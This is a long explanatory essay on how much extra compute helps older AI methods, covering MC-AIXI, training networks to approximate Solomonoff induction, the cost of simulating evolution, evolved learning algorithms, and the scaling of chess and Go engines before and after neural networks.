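Some of these scores are easy to judge. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the agent's best possible average against its expert opponent is 1/18, or about 0.056. The opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays at random, except that it repeats rock after winning with rock. The best strategy is to play scissors until rock beats it, then play paper, which averages 0.25 per turn. In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, a win is worth 2 points and takes at least three moves, so no player could average more than 0.67 per move.

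The benefit of tree search is clearest in Extended Tiger, where a tiger is behind one door and gold is behind the other. Opening the door to the gold earns 30 points, and opening the door to the tiger loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and reveals the tiger's position with 85% accuracy, but it works only while the agent is sitting, and the agent must stand up to open a door. The simpler planner evaluates each action by simulating random actions after it. In those simulations, it is equally likely to open either door after standing up, for an average of −35 points. Standing up therefore looks bad even when the agent knows where the gold is. The planner's score of −0.97 is close to what it would get by listening forever.

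The two Tiger tasks needed the most search, taking more than ten seconds per decision, while 1,000 simulations were enough for good results on most of the others. On several tasks the search tree made hardly any difference, and Veness and colleagues concede that good results on their modest tests depended more on learning an accurate model than on planning several steps ahead.

They also compared MC-AIXI with two other learners that use no neural networks. U-Tree splits its history into states when statistical tests suggest that they lead to different rewards. Active-LZ builds its model with a method from file compression. MC-AIXI matched or beat both wherever a comparison was possible. Active-LZ learned much more slowly, and it could not play noughts and crosses in a reasonable time because it has to list every possible percept on each turn. U-Tree did well on most tasks, but its tests limited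 it to 50,000 turns in two days of training. U-Tree had no public reference program, so Veness and colleagues wrote and tuned their own version, and its scores partly reflect their choices.

The Pacman task has about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent doesn't know the layout of the maze and detects only adjacent walls, any ghosts or food in its line of sight, the smell of nearby food, and whether a power pill is active. Its score rose steadily with more experience and more simulations. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, though it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with nothing in view. It didn't learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, but the published reward list gives no points for catching one. Nobody knows the best possible score, so we can't tell how close the agent came to it.

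### What more compute could repair

The slowest evaluation in the table, Extended Tiger, took about 17 hours on a workstation with eight processor cores, or around 10¹⁵ clock cycles if every core was busy. A leading company's annual compute budget of about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP is at least a trillion times as large. The agent already plays the eight small tasks nearly as well as possible, so extra search could improve its results only slightly.

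In Pacman, a trillion times more compute would extend exact planning by only about one and a half turns, because each turn multiplies the number of possible futures by 67 million. Sampling can look much further ahead when a few outcomes are far more likely than the rest, so in those cases search probably keeps improving over a wide range of compute. More planning could also reduce the need for random exploration. MC-AIXI lacks the compute to look far enough ahead to judge the value of new information, so in Pacman it began by acting almost entirely at random and halved the share of random actions about every 69,000 turns.

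The model is harder to improve. Veness and colleagues proved that its predictions converge on the true probabilities if the environment's rules stay the same and depend only on recent history short enough to fit within the trees. The total squared error then grows only with the logarithm of the number of turns. For the agent's actions to become optimal too, the environment must allow recovery from every mistake, and they admit that this part of the argument "isn't completely rigorous" for the actual program. The limit on history is severe in Pacman, where each turn takes 26 bits, so the trees' 96 bits cover fewer than four turns.

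Longer contexts take little extra computing per bit but can require vastly more experience. Suppose each bit repeats the one 30 places earlier nine times out of ten. A one-line program could state this rule, but a suffix tree has to branch on the 29 bits in between before it reaches the relevant one. It therefore has to collect evidence for each of 2³⁰ contexts, about a billion. More simulations don't help, because they use the same poor model. In a simulated game, extra compute can also generate extra experience, but in the worst case every additional bit of context doubles the amount required. A trillion times as much experience would then cover about 40 more bits, or one and a half turns of Pacman. Veness and colleagues were optimistic about scaling the agent up, but thought it unrealistic to expect this version to cope with real images or sound.

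### Choosing better features

They suggested replacing the most recent bits with a list of yes-or-no questions about the history. If the question is "was the bit 30 places ago a 1?", a tree needs two contexts instead of a billion, and the fast averaging still works. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022), by Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, is part of this line of work, which describes the agent's situation by logical properties instead of raw recent bits.

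This shifts the difficulty to finding the right questions. There are 2³⁰ possible histories of 30 bits, and so 2^(2³⁰) possible yes-or-no questions about them, far too many for a program to try. People can supply useful questions for a particular task, but a general agent would have to work them out from the data. This is called feature learning, and neural networks do it through gradient descent.

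Other work tries to reduce the computation that planning requires. In a preliminary experiment, Veness and colleagues used context tree weighting to predict which actions the search would choose, then replaced the random actions in the simulations with those predictions. This clearly improved results in the cheese maze. Self-AIXI, a theoretical agent from 2023, takes the idea further. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) explains that Self-AIXI learns to predict its own behaviour instead of searching through all future plans. It values each action by assuming that it will behave as predicted afterwards, and takes the best one. Its choices improve on its past behaviour and become the basis for later predictions.

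Under suitable assumptions, Self-AIXI's expected reward converges to AIXI's. But the proof measures expected reward by the agent's own beliefs, so the problem of dogmatism remains. Hayashi and Takahashi present no experiments and give no reason to think that Self-AIXI would find its model of the world with less compute.

### Training networks on random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried training neural networks to approximate Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence as if a random program had produced it, so a network that learned to predict the output of random programs perfectly would have learned Solomonoff induction. The researchers generated random programs in a simple language with seven instructions. Because some programs never stop, they ran each one for at most 1,000 steps and cut its output at 256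 symbols. They trained each network on 64 million sequences.

Larger networks predicted the output better, and all of them had lower log loss than a rough upper limit on Solomonoff induction's. Transformers trained on these programs were also slightly more accurate on a separate set of algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

In a separate experiment, Grau-Moya and colleagues compared networks directly with context tree weighting. They trained new networks on data generated from random suffix trees, for which context tree weighting is the best possible predictor. The largest transformer matched context tree weighting and the largest LSTM came close. That method needed no training, while each network was trained on about 16 billion symbols. However, the same networks could learn the algorithmic tasks when trained on them, without anyone deriving a new formula. On sequences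 four times longer than those in training, the transformers failed and the LSTMs did better.

A network only approximates the ideal mixture, and Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how much the remaining error can worsen its predictions. If the network's expected total log loss is η bits above the minimum, its total squared prediction error, averaged over the environments in its training mixture, is at most about 0.7η above that of the exact mixture. In a single environment with weight w, however, the extra error can be on the order of η/w. An environment that takes a 30-bit program to describe has a weight of about one in a billion, so even with η at 0.001 bits, a network could guess at random about a million times there. This barely affects its average loss, because the opening sequences that trigger the guessing almost never occur in training.

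Solomonoff's guarantee covers every computable environment, but even a very good approximation can lose that universality. Li and Teng show that giving a rare group of tasks a larger share of the training data restores a useful guarantee for that group, though someone must still choose which tasks get the larger share. Their theorems apply to any approximate predictor, neural or not. The proofs are very recent, and Li and Teng say they drafted them with AI tools and then checked them.

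### Does large-scale pretraining vindicate AIXI?

Genewein and colleagues connect these results to today's language models. Pretraining, the main stage in which a language model learns to predict text, minimises log loss over highly varied material, which favours models that capture the processes that produced it. On this view, pretraining approximates universal compression with limited resources, and the approximation improves with scale. Self-AIXI suggests that a predictor could in principle do most of what an agent does, so adding explicit planning to a pretrained model might produce a general agent.

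They call these arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". They also say that AIXI theory was arguably not the main driver of modern AI, and that scalable, practical algorithms derived from it remain elusive. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which sets limits on engines without explaining how to build a modern one.

AIXI theory deserves some credit for giving a reason to expect broad abilities from better prediction of varied data. Hutter acted on that idea in 2006 by setting up a prize for compressing human knowledge. But neural networks and context tree weighting can both be described as approximations of universal compression with limited resources, and context tree weighting even calculates its own mixture exactly. That description therefore can't explain why only the networks learned to write essays. A more likely explanation is that networks can represent many more kinds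 of pattern compactly, and that gradient descent finds useful ones without listing the alternatives. Neither of these advantages came from AIXI theory, so the success of pretraining is stronger evidence for the neural method than for AIXI as a way of building AI.

The general agent that Genewein and colleagues sketch is similar to MC-AIXI, with a pretrained network in place of the suffix trees. Such an agent could still use tree search, which would benefit from the better model. Without the network, MC-AIXI would need another way to discover useful features, and more compute alone doesn't provide one.

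## Could evolution or random program search have found modern AI?

Evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding of it, by copying organisms with random changes and keeping the lineages that reproduced best. It can't have worked by trying every possible design. The computer scientist Eric Baum very roughly estimates that 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived, and an exhaustive search with 10⁴⁰ trials would get no further than designs 133 bits long. Evolution needed so few trials because selection keeps partial successes and builds on them. Evolution's success is the strongest argument for brute compute, since a large enough simulation of it should also produce intelligence, even if the people running it never learn how intelligence works.

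Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish the argument about simulating evolution from a looser one, which says that a problem blind evolution could solve can't be too hard for engineers. The looser argument relies on engineers having good ideas, while in the simulation argument compute replaces those ideas.

### What it would cost to repeat evolution

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the cost in a 2020 report that forecasts AI progress from biological comparisons. As Epoch AI explains, the report treats compute as a key bottleneck. Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons, the number of animals alive at any moment and the computation in a typical animal's nervous system:

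10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The typical animal here is a nematode, a tiny worm. Larger animals hardly change the total. Today's humans, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, together perform slightly less computation than the worms.

The result is about 200 trillion times Grok 4's training compute. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach that amount about twenty years after Grok 4. Cotra used the estimate as a soft upper limit on what AI developers would need and gave it only 10% of the weight in her forecast.

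Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar estimate using insects. They assumed 10¹⁹ insects, each with as many neurons as a fruit fly, then multiplied by ten to account for other animals, for a total of 10²⁵ neurons. They calculated that repeating a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The lower figure looks like a mistake, because their least demanding neuron model takes about 1 FLOP per second per neuron, which gives 10³⁴. A year at that speed comes to 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, close to Cotra's total.

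They expected engineers to do better than evolution, because much of evolution's selection was for traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune defences, and it kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. But they couldn't tell whether avoiding this waste would reduce the compute needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Cotra's total would have to fall by more than 12 orders of magnitude to fit into a leading company's annual compute budget.

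Cotra's figure also covers only the computation inside nervous systems. A simulation of evolution would have to compute the planet the animals lived on as well. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt collected estimates of this extra computation. The forecaster Nuño Sempere's figures start at 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is negligible next to Cotra's 10⁴¹, while simulating the Earth molecule by molecule would take about 10⁶⁰.

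The gap comes from the level of detail. If the computer used as much computation for the world as for the nervous systems, or 10²⁵ FLOP per second, each square metre of the Earth's surface would get about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second, enough for a fairly detailed video game. Each worm's share would be only 10,000 FLOP per second, which would have to cover its body, its food and the soil around it. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for the simplest world that could still produce intelligence and made little progress. They also realised that an estimate for a simplified world would no longer be based on what evolution actually did.

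Ahuja and Schmidt propose an upper limit of 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, a fifth of Cotra's figure. They convert the sunlight that reached the Earth into computation at the efficiency of a human body, but their result is hard to reproduce. A billion years of sunlight is about 5 × 10³³ joules, and a body that uses 100 watts to perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs 10¹³ FLOP per joule. That gives roughly 5 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP, so their draft offers little reason to lower Cotra's estimate.

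### Would evolution succeed a second time?

These estimates assume that a repeat of evolution would produce intelligence again. Shulman and Bostrom question how we could know this. Intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Either way, anyone who asks will come from a planet where it did. If each attempt to simulate evolution has probability p of producing intelligence, success takes about 1/p attempts, and the expected compute rises to 10⁴¹/p FLOP. That is 10⁴⁷ FLOP if p is one in a million, and more than any physically possible computer could perform if p is one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

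Whether our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily depends on an unsettled question about probability. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from everyone who exists. A room number that low is certain if the coin landed heads but has only a 1% chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is now 100/101. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence favours worlds with more observers. This makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you see your room number. Seeing the low number cancels that factor and leaves even odds.

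The objection almost disappears under Self-Indication. If intelligence evolves easily, there would be up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us, and that factor outweighs nearly any evidence from biology. But the same reasoning makes it certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, as long as the prior probability of this was above zero. Shulman and Bostrom accept that some people will find such conclusions objectionable. Under Self-Sampling alone, the fact that we evolved is no evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, so we have to rely on the details of how life evolved.

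One such detail is that complex intelligence evolved several times. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, at least 560 million years ago, was a small wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved memory and tool use, as did crows and elephants on other branches. The selection effect guarantees that we find intelligence in our own ancestry, but not in theirs. But all these animals inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, so the comparison can't show how much luck it took for nervous systems to evolve. These animals may also think in ways that can't develop into human-level intelligence, much as a chess program can't develop into a general reasoner.

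The time intelligence took to evolve on Earth is also evidence of how many improbable steps it required. Suppose it required n steps in sequence, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within time t is proportional to tⁿ, so among planets that succeed within their habitable period T, the share that has succeeded by time t is (t/T)ⁿ. The Earth will be habitable for about 5.5 billion years in total, of which 4.4 billion have passed. The economist Robin Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, 21% of successful planets would be as early as ours, which is (4.4/5.5)⁷. With a hundred steps, the share would be about one in five billion. There were therefore probably few hard steps, but we can't tell from this how hard each one was, and a single step could account for odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

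The evidence suggests that evolution is fairly unlikely to have needed extreme luck to get from simple nervous systems to clever animals. The evidence against extreme luck is much weaker for the origin of neurons. Cotra's total of 10⁴¹ FLOP also starts with the first neurons, so it covers a search that already has neural networks to work with.

### Evolution inside a computer

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021) what people could have built with the ideas of 2020 and a trillion times more compute, or about 10³⁵ FLOP for one project ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude). In one of his scenarios, Crystal Nights, named after a Greg Egan story, developers fill a virtual world with simulated creatures and breed them for intelligence instead of relying on natural selection to favor it. Since 10³⁵ is a millionth of Cotra's total, breeding would have to be a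 million times as efficient as natural evolution, and more if simulating the virtual world takes a lot of compute. That is within the range of efficiency gains that Shulman and Bostrom considered possible, but nobody has measured the actual gain.

Kokotajlo didn't rely on this scenario when he said, in the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, that 10³⁵ FLOP would probably be enough for AI that transforms the world. He pointed to other scenarios, including OmegaStar, a vastly larger version of a game-playing neural network.

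Experiments with artificial life show that evolution in a computer can produce new strategies but stalls easily. In Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, programs competed for memory and processor time. Ray started with a single program of 80 instructions that copied itself. Mutations soon produced parasites of 45 instructions, which copied themselves by running their neighbours' code, and then hosts that resisted the parasites. But the easiest way to reproduce faster was to become shorter, and Tierra's programs never developed anything like the growing complexity of life on Earth.

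A later system, Avida, rewarded programs with extra processor time for doing logical operations. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003), the biologist Richard Lenski and colleagues ran 50 populations of 3,600 programs each. In 23 of the populations, programs evolved the hardest operation, which compares two numbers bit by bit and reports where they agree. When the researchers stopped rewarding the simpler operations, none of another 50 populations evolved it. Avida's success therefore depended on intermediate rewards that people had chosen. Choosing them was simple enough for logical operations, but nobody knows which rewards would lead to general intelligence, and more compute doesn't supply them, though it lets a population explore for longer.

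### Evolving a learning algorithm from arithmetic

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) tried to evolve machine learning algorithms. Each program had one part that set up a small memory, one that made a prediction from a single example, and one that changed the memory once given the correct answer. The programs could use 65 mathematical operations taught in school before calculus, so no operation calculated a gradient. The main search began with a population of empty programs. It repeatedly picked ten programs at random, added a randomly altered copy of the best of them, and deleted the oldest program in the population.

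Good programs were very rare. In a simple test with linear data, only one random program in 10 million beat a standard linear method, even though the researchers had fixed the programs' length and allowed only the necessary operations. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on this test, and its advantage grew on harder tasks. On data generated by a small neural network, random search found no solution.

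Evolution did find a two-layer neural network trained by gradient descent when it was given 100 networks with different weights to imitate. It had to find a general way of learning them, whereas with a single network it wrote that network's weights directly into the program. The researchers had again limited the operations to those such a network uses, which makes the rediscovery less surprising.

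The main experiments removed most of these restrictions. The programs had to tell two kinds of object apart in tiny pictures, which the researchers had shrunk further to speed up testing. With 10,000 processor cores each testing 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second for five days, one experiment could test roughly 10¹³ candidates. In 13 of 20 experiments, the winning program beat a two-layer network on pairs of objects that had not been used in the search. On the full-size pictures, the best program was right 84.1% of the time, against 82.2% for the network and 77.7% for a linear method. It compared each pair of input numbers using a single table of weights, and it trained that table by gradient descent, which the search had also discovered.

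If each core performed about 10 billion operations per second, an experiment used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, nearly a hundred times the compute used to train AlexNet, which could sort photographs into a thousand categories. The comparison favors AlexNet, because its training budget leaves out the decades of research that produced its design, while evolution had to find a design as well as train it. But people also gave the evolved programs a lot of help. They supplied the three-part structure and had to rewrite some winning programs by hand to make them work on larger pictures.

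Even with more compute, this setup would not have produced a modern image classifier. Its programming language couldn't express convolution, which applies the same small filter across a whole picture. It also had no loops, so evolution would have had to discover every layer of a deep network separately. A richer language would remove these limits but also contain many more useless programs.

Real and colleagues also measured the effect of compute on a simplified version of the task. They compared a basic search with one that shared programs between cores, avoided testing equivalent programs twice, used a second set of pictures and stopped testing poor candidates early. The table shows the average accuracy of the best program from each run, and how often the improved search beat a simple neural network.

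| Processor cores | Basic search | Improved search | Improved runs that beat the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70.0% | 70.5% | none |
| 100 | 70.0% | 71.4% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 70.3% | 73.8% | 53% |

How much the extra compute helped depended on the search method. The basic search gained almost nothing from a hundred times more cores, and even then it only did about as well as the improved search with 10 cores. This is what Xu's useful compute range would predict, although the measurements cover only a hundredfold range.

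Testing also takes more compute as the methods become more advanced. Training each of 10¹³ candidates with as much compute as AlexNet used would take about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, more than a hundred times a leading company's annual compute. Smaller tests would take less, but they would miss any method whose advantage appears only in large training runs.

### Letting a language model suggest the changes

More recent program searches replace random mutations with suggestions from a neural network. In FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, a language model reads some of the best programs so far and writes a new one, which an automatic test then scores. After sampling millions of programs, FunSearch found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three on a line, beating the previous record of 496. Its successor AlphaEvolve, from 2025, needs only thousands of samples. It found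 a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying the standard 1969 method twice.

In tests by AlphaEvolve's developers, the system performed worse without its evolutionary loop, without background information for the language model, or with only a small model. None of these tests replaced the language model with random mutations. Joel Lehman and colleagues had compared the two in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022). They planted bugs in a short program and counted how often a single change repaired it. As they added bugs, the success rate fell exponentially for random changes but much more slowly for a language model trained on programmers' edits.

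Evolution may contribute less to these systems than their names suggest. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026), Gideoni, Risi and Gal compared elaborate systems with simple alternatives, such as asking a language model for many separate programs and keeping the best. The simple methods did as well or better on mathematical problems, the design of AI agents and machine learning competitions. On the mathematical problems, the results depended most on how experts had framed the search and what they had told the model. Even the simple methods relied on a large neural network, so their success is not evidence that unguided search would do well.

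Even if an unguided search succeeded, it might not show that older methods can match modern AI. Natural evolution produced brains, which are networks of neurons, and AutoML-Zero found gradient descent starting from school arithmetic. If a search using 10⁴¹ FLOP found another neural network, compute would have replaced the researchers who invented the method, but the resulting AI would still use that method. The search would support the older methods only if it found a program that matches modern systems without using a deep neural network, and evolution on Earth gives no example of such a program.

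## How far does game-playing search go with more compute?

Games are a good place to measure what extra compute does for an older method. Programmers have run game-playing search on faster and faster computers since the 1950s, and programs and people can be rated on the same scale of strength.

Chess players use the Elo rating, which depends only on results. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If one player's rating is x points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

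E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400))

A rating lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 76%, 400 points gives 91%, and 800 points gives 99%. The grandmaster title requires a rating of 2500, according to Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. Garry Kasparov, world champion until 2000, peaked at 2851.

### What an extra turn costs

At best, alpha-beta search examines about the square root of the number of positions in a full search, because one good reply is enough to show that a move is bad. The program must check every answer to that reply to prove it is good, but it can ignore the other replies. It therefore has to consider every move only on every second turn.

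Go is a much larger game than chess. After one move by each side, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go (361 × 360). A good evaluation function for Go also proved hard to write, partly because a single stone can drastically change the value of a position (Tian and Zhu, 2015).

In chess, even with perfect pruning, each extra turn of look-ahead multiplies the work by about 6. Regan describes two shortcuts that helped programmers get this factor below 2. One is to search only the most promising moves to full depth and the rest less deeply. The other is to let the opponent move twice in a row and stop searching there if the position is still winning. Both shortcuts can miss a good move, but the work they save outweighs this overall. At a factor of 6, a thousand times more compute adds just under four turns of look-ahead, while at a factor of 2 it adds ten. Better software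 therefore made extra hardware more useful, even without neural networks.

### What faster computers did for chess

Around 1990, two groups of chess programmers made opposite predictions about extra search. Hans Berliner and colleagues had played versions of their program against each other and concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not reach world championship level in the foreseeable future. Feng-hsiung Hsu's team predicted that their own machine would reach a rating of 3400 if it could look 14 or 15 turns ahead. They later built Deep Blue for IBM, which used 30 ordinary processors and 480 special chess chips to examine about 200 million positions per second. In May 1997, it beat Kasparov by 3½ to 2½.

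Regan later used a modern engine to assess the moves in that match and rated Deep Blue's play at about 2850, give or take 190 points. That is above what Berliner expected but far below what Hsu predicted. Six games can't establish who was stronger. AI Impacts, a research project on the history and future of AI, notes that the top-rated program on the Swedish computer chess list did not pass the best human rating until 2006.

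Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, close to the Deep Blue team's planning figure of 200. Differences in compute accounted for 88% of the variation in strength. But the later programs had better software as well as faster computers, so the comparison attributes the gains from both to compute. Measuring the effect of compute alone requires running the same program with different amounts of compute.

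Houdini 3, a leading engine of 2013 that used no neural network, gained less from doubling its search as the search grew. It gained 280 points going from 4,000 to 8,000 positions per move, 179 going from 32,000 to 64,000, and 79 going from 2 million to 4 million. Stockfish 8, from 2016, gained 14 points when its time per game rose from 45 to 90 seconds, although that test had only 100 games. In all these tests the program played against a copy of itself, which tends to exaggerate the gains.

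Part of this flattening comes from chess itself, because strong players can often force a draw. Regan argues that if an engine can draw some share of its games against any opponent, that share limits how much higher anyone can be rated. With 10% draws and no wins, the engine scores 5%, so even a perfect opponent would be rated only about 510 points higher. An engine rated close to a perfect player has little left to gain from more compute or a better method.

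### Old and new engines on the same budget

*Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), by a LessWrong user called hippke, estimates how slow a computer could be and still play chess at Kasparov's level with modern software. He played 10,000 games between Stockfish 8, slower versions of itself and several older engines, limiting how many positions each could search, then used old benchmarks to convert the number of positions into processor speed. Stockfish 8 needed about 68 million instructions per second to reach Kasparov's level, a rating of 2850, and a 486 desktop computer from 1994 could manage 70 million. However, nobody ran the program on a real 486, and hippke left its memory at a modern size. A Pentium from 1995 ran Stockfish 8 at only about 6,200 positions per second, around one thirty-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed.

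Regan mentions a similar result from 2014, when a then-current engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine running on hardware fifty times as fast. None of these engines used neural networks. A comparison between "old" and "modern" AI can therefore depend heavily on which version of an older method one chooses.

Paul Christiano wanted to know how much of the progress in chess engines came from better programs and how much from designing programs for bigger computers. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, he offered prizes for an experiment with two matches. The first would run an old engine on its original hardware and measure how little compute a new engine needed to beat it. The second would run the new engine on modern hardware and measure how much compute the old engine needed to catch up. If new engines were better by a constant factor,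 the ratio of the old engine's compute to the new engine's would be the same in both matches.

Christiano inferred from hippke's graphs that hardware mattered more for reaching the chess level of 1995, and software for reaching that of 2015. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, he estimated that modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about one-fiftieth of the winner's compute, while modern hardware would have provided far more than 1,000 times as much compute. For the 2015 level, he thought that "you basically just can't scale old algorithms up to modern performance".

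Charlie Steiner, another participant, suggested a rough formula in which both of these claims hold: a program's rating is log(log(compute)) plus time, leaving out constants. Compute grows exponentially, so log(compute) is proportional to time t, and the yearly gain is 1/t + 1. The 1/t comes from hardware and shrinks every year, while the 1 comes from software and stays constant, so hardware matters more before t = 1 and software matters more afterwards. Steiner said he was only judging the graph by eye, so the formula is just a way to picture the result.

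There is less evidence for Christiano's claim about 2015 than for his claim about 1995. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke ran Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, against Stockfish on a modern computer. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, which shows that it was much weaker but not how much extra compute it would have needed to match Stockfish. Measuring that would have taken far more computer time than he had.

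He did measure a shorter period by comparing Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much compute to play equally well. A good desktop processor became about eight times as fast over those years, which was enough to close half of the 379-point gap between the two versions on an independent rating list. All the games were very fast, at 30 seconds or less. He expected the result to hold for slower games, but the older version would need more than 32 times the compute in those games if its gains from extra compute flatten sooner than the newer version's.

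The factor of 32 combines eight years of improvements to the search with whatever Stockfish gained from the small neural network it has used since version 12. The comparison still shows that an engine without a network could match one with a small network with a moderate increase in compute, at least in fast games.

In 2018, DeepMind published a more direct test, a match between Stockfish 8 and AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and relied on a large neural network. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It examined about 60,000 positions per second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish. DeepMind also tested AlphaZero with less time than Stockfish. AlphaZero stayed ahead with a tenth of the time but fell behind with a thirtieth. However, it ran on four of Google's AI chips, which can do far more arithmetic per second than Stockfish's 44 processor cores,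 so Stockfish needed less than thirty times AlphaZero's raw compute to pull ahead, and may not have needed more than AlphaZero used. This comparison excludes AlphaZero's training, which used thousands of such chips. In chess, the best older program could match the neural program of its day with an ordinary amount of extra compute.

### Go before neural networks

Early Go programs could not search every move, so they examined only a few plausible candidates. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, judging positions by simulated games was little more than a curiosity for years, until programmers combined it with a growing search tree in 2006. By 2013, Crazy Stone, a leading program, could beat the professional Yoshio Ishida if it started with four extra stones on the board.

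The best study of how such programs used compute is *PACHI* (Baudiš and Gailly, 2012), which describes their open-source program Pachi. They increased its search from about 16,000 to 8 million simulated games per move, while its opponent, Fuego, always used 550,000. Each doubling gained about 100 Elo points in the middle of the range and about 50 at the top, with no sign that the gains would stop altogether.

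Spreading the work over several machines was less efficient. Against Fuego, Pachi on 128 machines was 200 points stronger than on two, or about 33 points per doubling. When the two versions played each other, the difference was 340 points. Baudiš and Gailly consider self-play results misleading because a program that searches further is especially good at beating an opponent that plays the same way.

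The quality of the simulated games mattered as well as their number. *MoGo*, by Gelly, Wang and colleagues, describes another of the first successful programs. When it played its simulated games with completely random moves, running 70,000 simulations per turn, it won 46.9% of its games against GNU Go, a program built on hand-written knowledge. The researchers then added rules that matched small patterns of stones near the last move. After they had improved these rules for a few months, the program won 81% with the same number of simulations. This was a gain of about 270 Elo points, equivalent to several doublings of compute.

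Huang and Müller, in *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go*, tested what happens when the simulations are wrong. They ran ten programs on specially chosen positions on a small 9 × 9 board. In some of these, White had two groups of stones that any competent player could keep alive, but one of them often died in simulated games because the moves were careless. If each group survives in 60% of simulations, both survive in only 36%, so the program rates a winning position for White as a probable loss. More simulations measure the 36% more precisely but don't correct it, unless the search tree grows deep enough to cover both fights move by move.

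Increasing the search from 1,000 to 128,000 simulations helped most programs very little. On the strictest version of the test, Fuego judged none of the 15 positions correctly even with 128,000 simulations. Zen, whose simulations were slower and used much more Go knowledge, got most of them right. The developers of MoGo had run into the same limit. In *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues write that in some situations more time per move "does not solve anything".

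*A Dynamical Systems Approach for Static Evaluation in Go* (2011) argued that pure simulation search, without additional Go knowledge, would not reach professional level on large boards in the foreseeable future, because each gain in strength needed too much extra compute.

### What AlphaGo added

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) described AlphaGo in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*. The program used neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions, but it still ran ordinary simulations as well. On a single machine with five seconds per move, it won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. When it gave three of these programs four free moves at the start, it still won 77% of games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi.

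AlphaGo had more hardware than its opponents, with 48 processors and 8 graphics chips against Crazy Stone's 32 processors. A test on the same machine shows that the extra hardware explains little of AlphaGo's strength. With its search intact but simple pattern-matching formulas in place of both neural networks, AlphaGo was rated 1457. The move-suggesting network without any search was rated 1517. The full system, with search and both networks, was rated 2890.

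An improved version of that first network, again without search, beat Pachi in 85% of games even though Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that KataGo, a later free program in the style of AlphaGo, plays at the level of a weak professional without any search. Increasing its search from 8 to 512 simulated continuations per move adds over 1,400 points, or about 240 per doubling. These figures come from self-play and are probably inflated, but they suggest that a good network also makes search more productive.

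Thompson and colleagues found that Go programs gained 246 points for each tenfold increase in compute, almost the same as in chess. Their data includes AlphaGo and its successors, so we can't use the figure to estimate how far programs without neural networks would have gone. Compute also accounted for only 49% of the variation in strength in Go, compared with 88% in chess.

### Could more compute have closed the gap?

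DeepMind rated Crazy Stone at 1929 and rated its own later programs on the same scale. Pachi's measured gains suggest roughly how much more compute Crazy Stone would have needed to match each of them, if its gain per doubling of compute had stayed constant.

| Program | Rating | Extra compute at 100 points per doubling | Extra compute at 50 points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo on one machine (2015) | 2890 | 800 times | 600,000 times |
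| AlphaGo as it beat Lee Sedol (2016) | 3739 | 300,000 times | 80 billion times |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | 5185 | 6 billion times | 4 × 10¹⁹ times |

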